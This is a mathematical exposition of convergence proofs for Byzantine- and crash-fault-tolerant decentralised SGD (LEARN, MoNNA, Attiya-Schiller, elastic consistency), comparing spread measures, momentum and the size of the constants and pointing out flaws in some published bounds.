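The second term of ρₜ, the feedback, is at most 8ᾱL²η²/t^(3/2) because 1/αₜ is at most √t, so it fades as training goes on. From iteration (32ᾱL²η²)^(2/3) onwards, ρₜ is at most 3/4. LEARN sets η = δ/(12L), which makes this threshold (2ᾱδ²/9)^(2/3). For δ ≤ 1, the threshold is below 1 unless σ exceeds 4.5, so the bound of 3/4 usually holds from the first iteration.

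In that case, and because all workers start from the same parameters, repeated use of the recursion gives

uₜ₊₁ ≤ cₜ + (3/4)cₜ₋₁ + (3/4)²cₜ₋₂ + … + (3/4)ᵗ⁻¹c₁.

Lemma 8 bounds this sum by splitting it halfway:

- **Inputs from the second half of the iterations** are small. Each is at most η²B/(2(t/2)²) = 2η²B/t², and their weights add up to at most 4, so together they contribute at most 8η²B/t².
- **Inputs from the first half** can be as large as η²B/2, but their weights add up to at most 4(3/4)^(t/2). They contribute at most 2η²B(3/4)^(t/2).

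The exponential eventually falls much faster than 1/t². At t = 10 the old inputs still dominate the bound, with 0.47η²B against 0.08η²B for the recent ones. At t = 100, they contribute only about 0.1% as much as the recent ones. A large enough constant D covers both parts at every t, so

E Δ(θₜ)² ≤ D/t².

*Constrained Consensus* uses an older version of the same technique. It splits the sum at a fixed iteration after which every input is below some small ε, which proves that the spread tends to zero but does not show how fast. Letting the split point grow with t gives the rate.

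LEARN returns the models from an iteration drawn at random, so their expected squared spread is the average of uₜ over all T iterations. The sum of 1/t² never exceeds π²/6, so this average is at most 1.65D/T. It is therefore at most δ² once T is at least 1.65D/δ².

HOM-LEARN, the version for identically distributed data, has no agreement on gradients and therefore no factor 1/t². Its recursion is

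uₜ₊₁ ≤ (½ + L²η²)uₜ + 4η²hσₜ².

For η ≤ 1/(2L), the first factor is again at most 3/4. With batches of constant size, uₜ stays below 16η²hσₜ². For 90 honest workers, this allows a root-mean-square spread of up to 38ησₜ. Noise spread evenly over many coordinates would give only about 1.4ησₜ. The bound is so much larger mostly because it allows for one worker with very large noise.

### Largest distance or mean square?

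The factor h disappears if the proof tracks the mean-square spread

V(θ) = (1/h) Σⱼ ‖θ⁽ʲ⁾ − θ̄‖²

instead of the largest distance. Noise adds at most σ² to the mean-square spread of the gradients, however many workers there are, because an average over workers contains no maximum. For decentralised SGD without faults this is the usual choice, and *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (2020) builds its analysis on a recursion for V, which it calls the consensus distance.

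Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*, carry the method over to faulty workers. They require agreement to multiply V by at most some m < 1 and to shift the average by a squared distance of at most λV. Their algorithm also uses momentum, which only reduces the noise term in the following bound:

E V(θₜ) ≤ [18m(1 + m)/(1 − m)²] · η²(σ² + 3ζ²).

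The result holds for learning rates η up to (1 − m)/(L√(27m(1 + m))). This limit plays the same role as r(1 + 2ηL) < 1. For one round of nearest-neighbour averaging with n ≥ 11f, m is provably at most 9.88f/(n − f). With 100 workers and five faults, this upper bound on m is 0.52, which makes the factor in brackets 62 and allows η up to 0.10/L. At n = 11f, the upper bound is 0.988, the factor rises to about 245,000, and the largest permitted learning rate falls to 0.0016/L.

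The mean-square spread is also more useful than the largest distance for analysing training. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) uses the fact that the average of the honest gradients, each computed at a worker's own parameters, differs from the gradient at θ̄ by at most L√V. As with K and ζ, a single outlier among 90 workers can make the largest distance almost ten times √V, so a proof based on that distance could allow for almost ten times as much error.

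Even when V is small, one honest worker's parameters can be far from the others'. The squared largest distance between honest workers can be as much as 2hV, so a bound derived from V for every pair includes the factor h again. A contraction factor for the largest distance also does not apply directly to V. If a procedure multiplies the largest distance by r in each round, the general inequalities between the two measures imply only that R rounds multiply V by at most hr²ᴿ. For 90 honest workers and r = 1/2, this factor falls below 1 only after four rounds. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore prove contraction of V separately. *Screen Before You Fetch* instead assumes a recursion for V, so its bound for the whole network depends on that assumption.

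Converting a bound on mean-square spread into a bound on largest distance is easier than the reverse. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) calls an aggregation rule robust if its squared error is at most κV, where V is the mean-square spread of the honest vectors. Since V is at most Δ²/2, where Δ is the largest distance between any two honest vectors, the error is at most √(κ/2)·Δ.

*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024), which applies averaging agreement to reinforcement learning, uses the largest distance between parameters but measures it only among a subset of the honest agents, called the good agents. This gives stronger bounds than using the expected largest distance among all honest agents.

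*Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning* (2021) proves that, without faulty workers, decentralised SGD matches the convergence rate of centralised SGD once V is below a positive critical value, so closer agreement brings no further benefit. This value depends on L and σ², which are unknown in deep learning, so the paper estimates it experimentally. With faulty workers, reducing the spread probably still helps below that value, because the spread also limits how far the adversary can shift the average.

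### A small spread does not make a good model

The bound D/t² would hold even if a programming error changed the minus sign in LEARN's update to a plus, so that every honest worker computed θ + ηγ and increased its loss. The vectors γ and −γ have the same spread, and no step of the recursion uses the direction in which the workers move. The honest workers' models would become nearly identical while getting steadily worse.

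El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require two things of the returned models:

E Δ(θ)² ≤ δ²  and  E ‖∇ℒ̄(θ̄)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)²C²K².

The recursion bounds only the spread of the honest parameters. Whether training converges depends on the path of their average. An adversary can divert that average by shifting every honest worker's parameters in the same direction by the same amount, which leaves the spread unchanged.

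## How does a small spread lead to convergence?

The convergence proof treats the honest average θ̄ₜ as a single model trained by SGD with an imperfect gradient, although no worker computes this average. The loss at the average falls as long as the error in that gradient is smaller than the gradient itself.

### The effective gradient

In iteration t of LEARN, the average of the honest parameters moves from θ̄ₜ to θ̄ₜ₊₁. An ordinary gradient step with learning rate η would have made the same move with the vector

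Ḡₜ = (θ̄ₜ − θ̄ₜ₊₁) / η,

which El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the effective gradient. It reflects everything that moved the average, including whatever the faulty workers did. Its error is eₜ = Ḡₜ − ∇ℒ̄(θ̄ₜ).

Let gₜ⁽ʲ⁾ and γₜ⁽ʲ⁾ again be worker j's gradient before and after the first agreement, and φₜ⁽ʲ⁾ = θₜ⁽ʲ⁾ − ηγₜ⁽ʲ⁾ its parameters before the second. Then

Ḡₜ = ḡₜ + (γ̄ₜ − ḡₜ) + (φ̄ₜ − θ̄ₜ₊₁)/η.

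The average ḡₜ itself differs from ∇ℒ̄(θ̄ₜ) because each worker computed its gradient at its own parameters and from a sample of the data. So the error has four parts, bounded as follows.

| Part of the error | Bound on its size | As t grows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients taken at different parameters | LΔ(θₜ) | falls like 1/t |
| Average of the workers' gradient noise | σₜ/√h | falls as batches grow |
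| Shift from agreement on parameters, divided by η | (C/η)Δ(θₜ) + CΔ(gₜ)/t | falls like 1/t |
| Shift from agreement on gradients | CΔ(gₜ) | tends to CK |

The noise bound is a root mean square, and it contains √h because independent errors partly cancel. The third row follows from the definition of averaging agreement, which implies that the second agreement shifts the average by at most C times the spread of the vectors φₜ⁽ʲ⁾. That spread is at most Δ(θₜ) + ηΔ(γₜ), and the first agreement reduces Δ(γₜ) to at most Δ(gₜ)/t.

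### Why the spread has to shrink faster than the learning rate

The same parameter spread appears in the first and third rows, but the third row multiplies it by a much larger factor. With LEARN's learning rate η = δ/(12L), that factor, C/η, equals 12CL/δ. For C = 0.69 and δ = 0.1, it is about 83L, compared with L in the first row.

The division by η arises because a gradient step moves the average by η times the length of the gradient, while agreement can shift it by C times the spread, whatever the learning rate. If η = 0.01 and the honest parameters are 0.01 apart when agreement starts, the adversary can shift the average by 0.0069 in one iteration, as far as a gradient of length 0.69 would. If halving η also halves the spread, the adversary's shift still corresponds to a gradient of length 0.69.

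A spread proportional to η therefore leaves a constant error, however small η is. LEARN avoids this because its expected squared spread is at most D/t², so the third part of the error disappears over time even with η fixed.

The fourth part remains, because heterogeneity can keep the gradients K apart even at identical parameters. To combine the parts, El-Mhamdi and colleagues again apply Young's inequality with αₜ, this time separating the fourth part from the other three. The result is

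E ‖eₜ‖² ≤ (1 + αₜ)²(1 + κₜ)C²K² + c₁/t^(3/2) + c₂σₜ,

where κₜ is at most 12ᾱ/t^(3/2), and c₁ and c₂ are constants that can be computed from L, C, h, η, σ and K. One factor of 1 + αₜ comes from this split, the other from the earlier bound on the gradient spread.

### From a small error to a falling loss

An L-smooth loss cannot curve upwards by more than L in any direction, so a step of −ηḠₜ changes it in a predictable way:

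ℒ̄(θ̄ₜ₊₁) ≤ ℒ̄(θ̄ₜ) − η Ḡₜ·∇ℒ̄(θ̄ₜ) + (Lη²/2)‖Ḡₜ‖².

If η is at most 1/L, the last term is at most (η/2)‖Ḡₜ‖². Completing the square then gives

ℒ̄(θ̄ₜ₊₁) ≤ ℒ̄(θ̄ₜ) − (η/2)‖∇ℒ̄(θ̄ₜ)‖² + (η/2)‖eₜ‖².

By the descent inequality, the loss must fall whenever the true gradient is longer than the error. Once the gradient is shorter than the error, the inequality allows the loss to rise, so the adversary may be able to stop further progress. The inequality needs no assumption about the direction of the error or how the adversary chose it.

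Adding up the inequality over T iterations cancels all the losses except the first and the last. The last is at least 0, because the losses are non-negative, and the first is at most a known bound ℒₘₐₓ. Dividing by ηT/2 leaves

(1/T) Σₜ E ‖∇ℒ̄(θ̄ₜ)‖² ≤ 2ℒₘₐₓ/(ηT) + (1/T) Σₜ E ‖eₜ‖².

The left-hand side is the expected squared gradient at an iteration drawn uniformly at random, which is the one LEARN returns. On the right, the first term falls like 1/T. The second approaches C²K² if the noise becomes small enough. For any δ between 0 and 3, a long enough run therefore achieves

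E ‖∇ℒ̄(θ̄)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)²C²K².

Theorem 1 of El-Mhamdi and colleagues combines this result with the bound E Δ(θ)² ≤ δ² on the spread. They use the inequality above only for HOM-LEARN. For LEARN, they use a looser inequality that multiplies the error term by (1 + δ/6)/(1 − δ/6), and this looser inequality is why they tie η to δ.

### How long is a long enough run?

LEARN needs on the order of 1/δ³ iterations, and its batch size must grow to order 1/δ² so that the noise term c₂σₜ falls to order δ.

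The number of iterations depends on two steps in the proof and on the small learning rate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues first train until every excess term is of order δ, which takes about 1/δ² iterations. They then bound the error in all earlier iterations by its worst possible value and train about 1/δ times longer, so that those iterations are a small fraction of the total. The small learning rate also increases the number of iterations, because the proof requires ℒₘₐₓ/(ηT) to be of order δ², and η is proportional to δ.

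A more direct calculation shows that about 1/δ² iterations are enough. It uses the descent inequality above, with η = 1/(12L) for every δ and bₜ = t throughout. Both αₜ and σₜ then fall like 1/√t, and the average of 1/√t over T iterations is at most 2/√T. The squared gradient therefore exceeds C²K² by at most a constant times 1/√T. The data each worker processes falls from order 1/δ⁵ to order 1/δ⁴, so halving δ multiplies the gradient computation by 16 instead of 32.

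The constants are too large for either calculation to predict real training times. With 100 workers, ten of them faulty, C = 0.69, δ = 0.1 and L = K = σ = ℒₘₐₓ = 1, the published formulas require more than 10²⁰ iterations. The direct calculation with the same c₂ requires about 4 × 10¹⁰, which is still large mostly because c₂ contains the pessimistic factor h from the bound on the noise spread. The theorem is more useful for identifying which errors disappear and which one remains.

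The required number of iterations also grows without limit as K approaches 0, because the target (1 + δ)²C²K² approaches 0. Theorem 1 therefore assumes K > 0. HOM-LEARN covers the case K = 0 with an absolute target, E ‖∇ℒ̄(θ̄)‖² ≤ δ². The error in its effective gradient has only the first three parts, and all three shrink to 0 as the batches grow. Noise now contributes to the shift caused by agreement on parameters.

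With batch size bₜ = t and a fixed learning rate, the bounds for HOM-LEARN imply that about 1/δ² iterations are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Each worker then processes about 1/δ⁴ data points. Ordinary SGD on one machine needs the same order of data for the same target, so the growing batches do not make training less data-efficient. But these bounds do not show that adding workers reduces the data each one must process.

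### What the theorem guarantees

By the theorem, the honest average is nearly stationary, meaning that the gradient of ℒ̄ is small there. A small gradient does not guarantee a small loss or even a local minimum, as the double-well loss showed.

The guarantee also holds on average over runs and over the random choice of iteration. By Markov's inequality, the gradient is longer than 2(1 + δ)CK with probability at most 1/4. But the workers cannot pick the best iteration, because none of them can compute the gradient of ℒ̄.

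A gradient of length CK may not be small. If C = 0.69 and K = 1, the root-mean-square bound for δ = 0.1 is 0.76, so a model that starts with a gradient of length 0.7 meets it without any training. A smaller C reduces this kind of error, but no algorithm can remove it completely. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least μ > 0 in every direction, the guarantee also limits the distance to the minimum, which is at most the length of the gradient divided by μ.

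Smoothness extends the result from the average to the models that workers actually hold. Worker j's parameters are at most Δ(θ) from the average, so

‖∇ℒ̄(θ⁽ʲ⁾)‖ ≤ ‖∇ℒ̄(θ̄)‖ + LΔ(θ).

The root mean square of the left-hand side is at most (1 + δ)CK + Lδ, which is 0.86 in the example if L = 1. This bound concerns the average loss ℒ̄. The gradient of worker j's own loss can be longer by up to K, so a model that suits the group may fit one worker's data poorly.

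### When workers crash but send nothing false

Stronger results are possible if faulty workers can only stop (crash faults). Attiya and Schiller (2022), in *Asynchronous Fully-Decentralized SGD in the Cluster-Based Model*, study this case for asynchronous training with identically distributed data, so there is a single loss ℒ. Workers in the same cluster can also read and write a shared memory. If every cluster has one worker, this is the usual message-passing network.

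Each iteration of their algorithm for non-convex losses has three steps:

1. Every worker computes a gradient from one data point and sends it to the others.
2. It waits for q gradients, where q is at most n − f, and takes a step along their plain average.
3. The workers run approximate agreement with convex validity on the resulting parameters, which requires a majority of workers to survive.

Plain averaging is safe here because every gradient that arrives is genuine. All workers start from the same parameters, and each returns its own parameters from the same randomly chosen iteration.

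Convex validity lets the proof follow each worker separately instead of the average. Worker j's new parameters must be a weighted average Σₖ wₖφ⁽ᵏ⁾ of the workers' parameters after step 2. If ḡ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the average gradient that worker k used, the effective gradient of worker j is

G⁽ʲ⁾ = (θ⁽ʲ⁾ − Σₖ wₖθ⁽ᵏ⁾)/η + Σₖ wₖḡ⁽ᵏ⁾.

The first term is at most the parameter spread divided by η. The second term is a weighted average of genuine gradients taken at nearby parameters. So worker j follows a noisy version of its own true gradient, plus an error that goes to zero as the spread does.

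Attiya and Schiller then treat the noise differently from the rest of the error. If the noise averages to zero whatever the current parameters are, its product with the true gradient has expectation zero. The noise then affects the expected loss only through the squared term of the smoothness inequality, which has a factor of η². In the LEARN proof, by contrast, the squared noise has a factor of η, because an adversary that sees the noise can choose its messages accordingly. With crash faults, a lower learning rate can therefore substitute for larger batches.

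With η = √(q/T), where T is at least 16L²q, their bound for every surviving worker j is

E ‖∇ℒ(θ⁽ʲ⁾)‖² ≤ 4(ℒ(θ₁) − ℒ* + σ²L)/√(qT) + (8T/q + 8L²)S.

Here ℒ* is a lower bound on the loss and S is the largest expected squared distance between two workers' parameters in any iteration. Attiya and Schiller summarise the rate as O(1/√(qT) + TΔ), where Δ stands for S. The factor T again comes from dividing by the learning rate, since 8T/q equals 8/η².

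A squared distance proportional to η² would therefore leave a constant error here too. Attiya and Schiller avoid it by running enough agreement rounds in each iteration to multiply the squared distance by η/4. Their recursion for it is

s′ ≤ s/2 + σ²η³/q,

so the squared distance stays below 2σ²η³/q. Dividing by η² leaves a term proportional to η/q, which equals 1/√(qT). The total bound is then of order 1/√(qT), the same as for SGD on one machine with batches of size q. Doubling q halves the number of iterations needed for a given accuracy.

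Agreement in each iteration takes on the order of log T rounds. After R communication rounds in total, the bound is of order log R/√(qR). The analysis of LEARN counts only iterations.

If the workers start from different parameters, Attiya and Schiller add an agreement step before the first iteration. They give an example in which the workers never reach a small gradient without this step, but the example uses a learning rate above 1/L, which the convergence theorem does not allow.

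### The weights must not depend on the noise

The proof treats the weights wₖ as fixed numbers. But the agreement algorithm uses MidExtremes, which moves each worker to the midpoint of the two received vectors that are farthest apart. The gradient noise affects which two vectors are chosen, so the midpoint can be biased even when the noise averages to zero.

For example, let the loss be θ²/2, so that the gradient is θ plus noise. The noise is −1 with probability 3/4 and +3 with probability 1/4. There are five workers and f = 1. Each uses only its own gradient (q = 1), and all receive the same four values in the agreement. The midpoint of the four noise values is

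- −1 with probability 81/256, when all four are −1,
- 3 with probability 1/256, when all four are 3,
- 1 with probability 174/256, when both values occur.

Its average is 3/8 instead of 0, so every step is biased in the same direction. The parameters drift from 0 to around −3/8, where the expected squared gradient is at least 9/64, or about 0.14. The published bound for this example is 108/√T, which is 0.108 after a million iterations. The theorem therefore fails for at least one noise distribution it is meant to cover.

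This problem does not arise in a message-passing network if each worker moves to the plain average of the n − f vectors it receives. Attiya and Schiller assume that the adversary fixes the order of deliveries in advance, so the weights in this average do not depend on the noise. Any two groups of n − f workers differ in at most f members, so each round multiplies the spread by at most f/(n − f), which is below 1 when n > 2f. The output still satisfies convex validity, and the rest of the argument holds.

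Plain averaging is also faster when few workers crash. With n = 100, f = 10, q = 90 and T = 900,000, the learning rate is 0.01 and agreement has to reduce the squared spread to 0.0025 times its initial value. Plain averaging does this in two rounds. MidExtremes in a message-passing network would need 45, based on its guaranteed factor, and Attiya and Schiller's version for clusters would need 141. Plain averaging works only because crashed workers never send false values.

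### Strongly convex losses need no agreement

If the loss is strongly convex, gradient steps alone bring workers closer together. When two workers use exact gradients and a learning rate η of at most 1/L, one step multiplies their squared distance by at most 1 − ημ. For example, with the loss θ²/2 and η = 0.1, workers at −1 and 1 move to −0.9 and 0.9 without exchanging any messages.

Attiya and Schiller's algorithm for this case therefore has no separate agreement phase. Each worker takes a step along its own gradient, sends out its new parameters, waits for q parameter vectors and moves to their average. With a learning rate that falls as 1/t, the expected squared distance to the minimum and the expected squared distance between any two workers' parameters both fall at a rate of 1/(qT).

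The published theorem also divides the effect of the starting distance by q. This cannot be right for short runs, because averaging over more workers does not speed up gradient descent without noise. The effect of the starting distance is at most proportional to 1/T^(βμ), where β/t is roughly the learning rate and the theorem requires βμ > 1. It therefore eventually becomes smaller than the noise term, so the rate of 1/(qT) still holds for long runs.

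The algorithm works even if the network splits into groups that cannot communicate, as long as each group has at least q workers. The groups independently approach the same minimum, and communication only reduces their noise. This requires the workers' data to be identically distributed. Otherwise, each isolated group would approach the minimum of its own average loss.

### Elastic consistency

Nadiradze, Markov and colleagues (2020), in *Elastic Consistency*, give a more general form of the argument for systems in which every gradient is genuine. They imagine a global parameter vector θₜ that receives all the updates, while worker i computes its gradient at a possibly outdated or incomplete copy vₜ⁽ⁱ⁾. The system is elastically consistent if, for some constant B,

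E ‖θₜ − vₜ⁽ⁱ⁾‖² ≤ η²B²

for every worker and iteration. So the copies may stay at a distance proportional to the learning rate from the global parameters, which would leave a constant error in LEARN.

The condition is enough here because no agreement step moves the global parameters. Only gradients change them, and a copy at distance ηB produces a gradient error of at most LηB. This corresponds to the first row of the table for LEARN. The error is not divided by η, so it disappears as the learning rate falls.

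For n workers that combine their gradients in each iteration, with η = √(n/T) and T at least 64L²n, Nadiradze and colleagues prove that the smallest expected squared gradient over all iterations is at most

8(ℒ(θ₁) − ℒ* + Lσ²)/√(nT) + 4L²B²n/T + 16L³B²n^(3/2)/T^(3/2).

The terms with B fall faster than the others, so the mismatch between copies matters less in longer runs. With n = 100, L = 1 and B = σ, the larger B term falls below the noise term after 250,000 iterations.

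The constant B depends on the system. The following values assume that the mean squared length of a gradient is at most M².

| Why the copies differ | B |
|---|---|
| Up to f crashes or missing messages in a synchronous network | Mf/n |
| Messages that arrive up to τ iterations late | (n − 1)τM/n |
| Delays of up to τ iterations in a shared memory with d parameters | √d · τM |
| Compression that loses up to a share γ of a vector's squared length, with the loss carried over to later messages | M√((2 − γ)γ/(1 − γ)³) |

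For crashes and missing messages, workers can reduce B to order σf/n by using their own gradient in place of each missing one, since the two differ mainly by sampling noise.

Large mismatches can slow training down. Nadiradze and colleagues construct a quadratic loss and a worst-case choice of copies for which reaching an expected squared error of ε takes at least on the order of (B²/ε) log(1/ε) iterations. In practice, allowing small mismatches can save time. In a test with two GPUs and an image classifier, they let each machine start its next pass after receiving about 80% of the updated parameters, which made training about 20% faster with no loss of accuracy.

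This argument covers workers that crash, but not workers that may send anything. A worker that crashes while sending its gradient may reach only some of the others. Their copies then differ by that one gradient, with weight η/n, and the difference cannot grow because the worker sends nothing more. After f crashes, the total difference is at most of order ηMf/n. A faulty worker that keeps running can send conflicting vectors of any length in every iteration, so no constant B bounds the accumulated differences.

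## Can the method work without ever larger batches?

LEARN controls gradient noise by using larger batches as training goes on. With a batch of t data points at iteration t, each worker processes about two million points in 2,000 iterations, compared with 2,000 if it used one point per iteration. Workers can instead reduce noise by reusing gradients from earlier iterations, through either momentum or variance reduction.

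### How noise helps an attacker

Suppose a server trains a one-parameter model with ten workers, two of them faulty. The true gradient is 0.1, and each honest worker's estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The server discards the two lowest and the two highest values and averages the other six. If both faulty workers send −100, the server discards those values and the two highest honest ones. The expected average is then about −0.22 instead of 0.1, so on average the update moves the parameter in the direction that increases the loss.

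The honest workers' errors would cancel over many iterations, but this bias has the same sign every time. Only reducing the noise helps, since lowering the learning rate shrinks the useful step and the bias by the same factor. If the errors were ±0.1, the bias would be ten times smaller and the expected result would be 0.068, which has the right sign. A worker needs a batch of about 100 points to reduce its noise that much, and the batch has to keep growing as the true gradient gets smaller.

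### Averaging over time

With momentum, worker j replaces its current gradient by a running average of all its gradients so far:

mₜ⁽ʲ⁾ = β mₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾ + (1 − β) gₜ⁽ʲ⁾, with 0 ≤ β < 1.

The noise in this average has variance at most σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β). For β = 0.99 this bound is σ²/199, the same as for a batch of 199 points, although the worker computes only one new gradient per iteration.

The workers have to average their gradients over time before the server applies the filter. If the server in the example filtered the raw gradients and then averaged its results over time, it would get a steady −0.22. If each worker instead sends its momentum with β = 0.99, the honest values are about 14 times closer together, and the expected result is about 0.07. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that combining momentum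 with filtering works with a trusted server whenever n > 2f and all workers draw from the same data distribution. The proof relies on the honest workers' momentums moving closer together during training.

When workers have different data, their true gradients differ, and momentum cannot remove these differences. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to apply momentum at the server instead. But local momentum does not increase these differences at any given parameters, because two running averages never differ by more than the largest difference between the gradients in them. Momentum at the server also leaves all the noise in the vectors that the filter receives.

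The disadvantage of momentum is that it relies on old gradients. With β = 0.99, the gradients in mₜ are 99 iterations old on average, and the model may have moved a long way since they were computed.

### MoNNA

In *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*, Farhadkhani and colleagues bring local momentum to training without a server. Their algorithm, MoNNA, starts all workers from the same parameters. In each iteration, worker j does the following:

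1. It computes a gradient from one data point and updates its momentum.
2. It takes the step φ⁽ʲ⁾ = θ⁽ʲ⁾ − ηm⁽ʲ⁾.
3. It broadcasts φ⁽ʲ⁾ and waits for n − f − 1 vectors from other workers.
4. It discards the f vectors farthest from its own φ⁽ʲ⁾ and averages the remaining n − 2f, including its own. The result is its new θ⁽ʲ⁾.

Step 4 is nearest-neighbour averaging. The workers do not run a separate agreement on gradients, and one agreement round per iteration is enough if n ≥ 11f. At the end, each worker returns its parameters from a random iteration. The theorem holds for every honest worker separately, so the workers do not need the shared seed that LEARN uses.

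The broadcast in step 3 uses signatures to do the same job as consistent broadcast. The sender signs its vector and sends it to everyone. Each recipient signs the first vector it receives from that sender in that round and returns only the signature. When the sender has signatures from more than (n + f)/2 workers, including itself, it sends them to everyone as proof. Any two groups of that size share an honest worker, who signs only one vector, so a sender cannot get proofs for two different vectors in the same round. The paper's threshold is one signature too low when n + f is even. Each recipient gets the full vector from each sender only once, so 100 workers send 9,900 vectors per iteration. LEARN sends 158,400 at t = 1,000 with ten faulty workers.

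Nearest-neighbour averaging resembles the variant of MDA that also discards the vectors farthest from the worker's own. That variant has a contraction factor of 5f/(n − 2f). The broadcast improves the factor to 3f/(n − 2f), because two honest workers' groups now differ in at most 2f members, and at most f of the differing vectors are faulty.

### Agreement measured in squares

MoNNA's proof relies on the condition on the mean-square spread V mentioned earlier, which is called (α, λ)-reduction. If agreement turns honest vectors x⁽ʲ⁾ into y⁽ʲ⁾, the condition is

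V(y) ≤ αV(x)  and  ‖ȳ − x̄‖² ≤ λV(x).

Here α is the earlier factor m. It corresponds to the square of a contraction factor, so halving every distance gives α = 1/4. Similarly, λ corresponds to the square of an averaging constant. Since V is at most Δ²/2, a procedure with a given λ has C ≤ √(λ/2). Conversely, a given C implies only λ ≤ 2hC².

To find α for nearest-neighbour averaging, compare the results of two honest workers p and q. Their difference is 1/(n − 2f) times a sum of at most 4f vectors, each of which runs from p's or q's own vector to some other vector. If p keeps a faulty vector, it must have discarded an honest one at least as far away. The proof can therefore replace the squared distance to the faulty vector by a squared distance between two honest workers. The squared length of a sum of 4f vectors is at most 4f times the sum of their squared lengths, and averaging over all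 pairs p and q gives

α = 8f(n − f)/(n − 2f)².

This is below 1 only if n is more than about 10.9f, which explains the condition n ≥ 11f. Under that condition, α is at most the 9.88f/(n − f) given earlier, and Farhadkhani and colleagues show that λ = 9f/(n − f).

### Without momentum, the noise leaves a permanent error

With β = 0, Farhadkhani and colleagues bound the expected squared gradient by a quantity of order

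√(σ²/(nT)) + λ(σ² + ζ²)/(1 − α)².

A longer run removes only the first term. With 100 workers and one fault, the full constants make the second term 89(3σ² + ζ²).

The σ² remains because noise spreads the parameters apart by an amount proportional to ησ, and a spread proportional to η leaves a constant error in the effective gradient. LEARN's growing batches shrink σ, while momentum reduces the noise before it can spread the parameters apart.

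### Two spreads that feed each other

Momentum complicates the recursion for the parameter spread. Workers with different parameters compute different gradients, their momentums retain those differences for many iterations, and the momentums in turn push the parameters further apart. Writing V(θₜ) and V(mₜ) for the expected mean-square spreads of parameters and momentums, the proof obtains

V(θₜ₊₁) ≤ ((1 + α)/2) V(θₜ) + [α(1 + α)/(1 − α)] η² V(mₜ)

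V(mₜ) ≤ 3σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β) + 9ζ² + 9L² · (1 − β) Σₛ βᵗ⁻ˢ V(θₛ).

The last sum runs over all iterations s up to t. Its weights add up to at most 1, so if V(θₛ) has never exceeded X, the feedback term is at most 9L²X. A long memory therefore spreads the feedback over time without increasing this bound.

Inserting the second inequality into the first gives feedback of at most 9α(1 + α)η²L²X/(1 − α). If η is at most (1 − α)/(L√(27α(1 + α))), this is no more than (1 − α)X/3. The next spread is then at most

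[(1 + α)/2 + (1 − α)/3] X + D = [(5 + α)/6] X + D,

where D collects the contributions of σ² and ζ². The factor in brackets is below 1, so X = 6D/(1 − α) is never exceeded. Written out, this is the earlier bound on V(θₜ), with σ² multiplied by (1 − β)/(1 + β). So the same learning-rate limit controls both spreads. A β close to 1 nearly removes the noise from the bound but does not affect ζ².

### Balancing noise against lag

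A larger β also makes the momentum more out of date. Let wₜ be the average momentum of the honest workers minus the average of their true gradients at their current parameters. It contains both the remaining noise and the lag. In the inequality for the loss, it adds (3η/2)‖wₜ‖², which could cancel the progress from the gradient step. The proof therefore follows the loss and this error together, in the potential function

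Φₜ = E[ℒ̄(θ̄ₜ) − ℒ* + ‖wₜ‖²/(4L)],

where ℒ* is the minimum of ℒ̄.

MoNNA sets β² = 1 − 12ηL. To first order, and ignoring new errors, this shrinks ‖wₜ‖² by a fraction of about 6.9ηL per iteration. The second part of Φ therefore falls by about 1.7η‖wₜ‖², which more than offsets the 1.5η‖wₜ‖² in the loss. If β were much closer to 1, old errors would fade too slowly to provide this offset, while a much smaller β would leave more noise.

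The result is

Φₜ₊₁ ≤ Φₜ − (η/4) E ‖∇ℒ̄(θ̄ₜ)‖² + 36η²Lσ²/h + terms from the spreads and the shift.

Summing this over all iterations and dividing by ηT/4 bounds the average squared gradient. The remaining noise terms are proportional to the learning rate η, so they vanish as η goes to zero. For long runs, the theorem sets η proportional to 1/√T, which also moves the momentum coefficient β towards 1. MoNNA therefore averages over more past gradients in longer runs instead of using larger batches, but the user has to fix the number of iterations T in advance.

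### The theorem and its constants

For n ≥ 11f, every honest worker's returned parameters satisfy

E ‖∇ℒ̄(θ⁽ʲ⁾)‖² ≤ 2√(c₀c₂Lσ²/T) + c₃ζ² + terms of order 1/T,

with

- c₀ = 12(ℒ̄(θ₁) − ℒ*)
- c₁ = 18α(1 + α)/(1 − α)²
- c₂ = 72[3/(n − f) + 2c₁ + (9λ/2)(2c₁ + 3)]
- c₃ = 6[6c₁ + (9λ/2)(4c₁ + 9)].

(The published c₂ has an additional factor L, which counts L twice.) Farhadkhani and colleagues summarise the bound as

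O(√(σ²(1 + f)/(nT)) + (f/n)ζ²).

The ζ² term has the same order as an error that no algorithm can avoid. To halve the error allowed above this term, each worker needs four times as much data. With LEARN, each worker needs 32 times as much according to the published proof, or 16 times as much by the more direct calculation. The summary implies that MoNNA needs only 1 + f times as many gradients as training without faults.

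The full constants are much less favourable. For n = 100 and f = 1, α is 0.0998, λ is 0.0909 and c₁ is 2.44, so c₃ = 6(14.63 + 7.67) ≈ 134. At n = 11f, α is 0.988, c₁ is about 245,500, and c₃ is about 3.3 × 10⁷. The table compares training with 100 workers to what the same theorem gives with no faults.

| Faulty workers | α | Gradients needed, from the summary | Gradients needed, with full constants | c₃ |
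|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | × 2 | × 271 | 134 |
| 5 | 0.52 | × 6 | × 13,000 | 5,500 |
| 9 | 0.98 | × 10 | × 22 million | 8.8 million |

The order notation omits the factor 1/(1 − α)², which is bounded for all n ≥ 11f but reaches about 6,900 at the limit. It also omits large constants unrelated to α. Even with one fault, a bound of 134ζ² is too loose to show much about whether training has made progress. LEARN's guarantee is far stronger here. Its averaging constant with MDA is about 0.032 for n = 100 and f = 1, so C²K² is at most 0.2ζ², even if K² takes its largest possible value, 2hζ².

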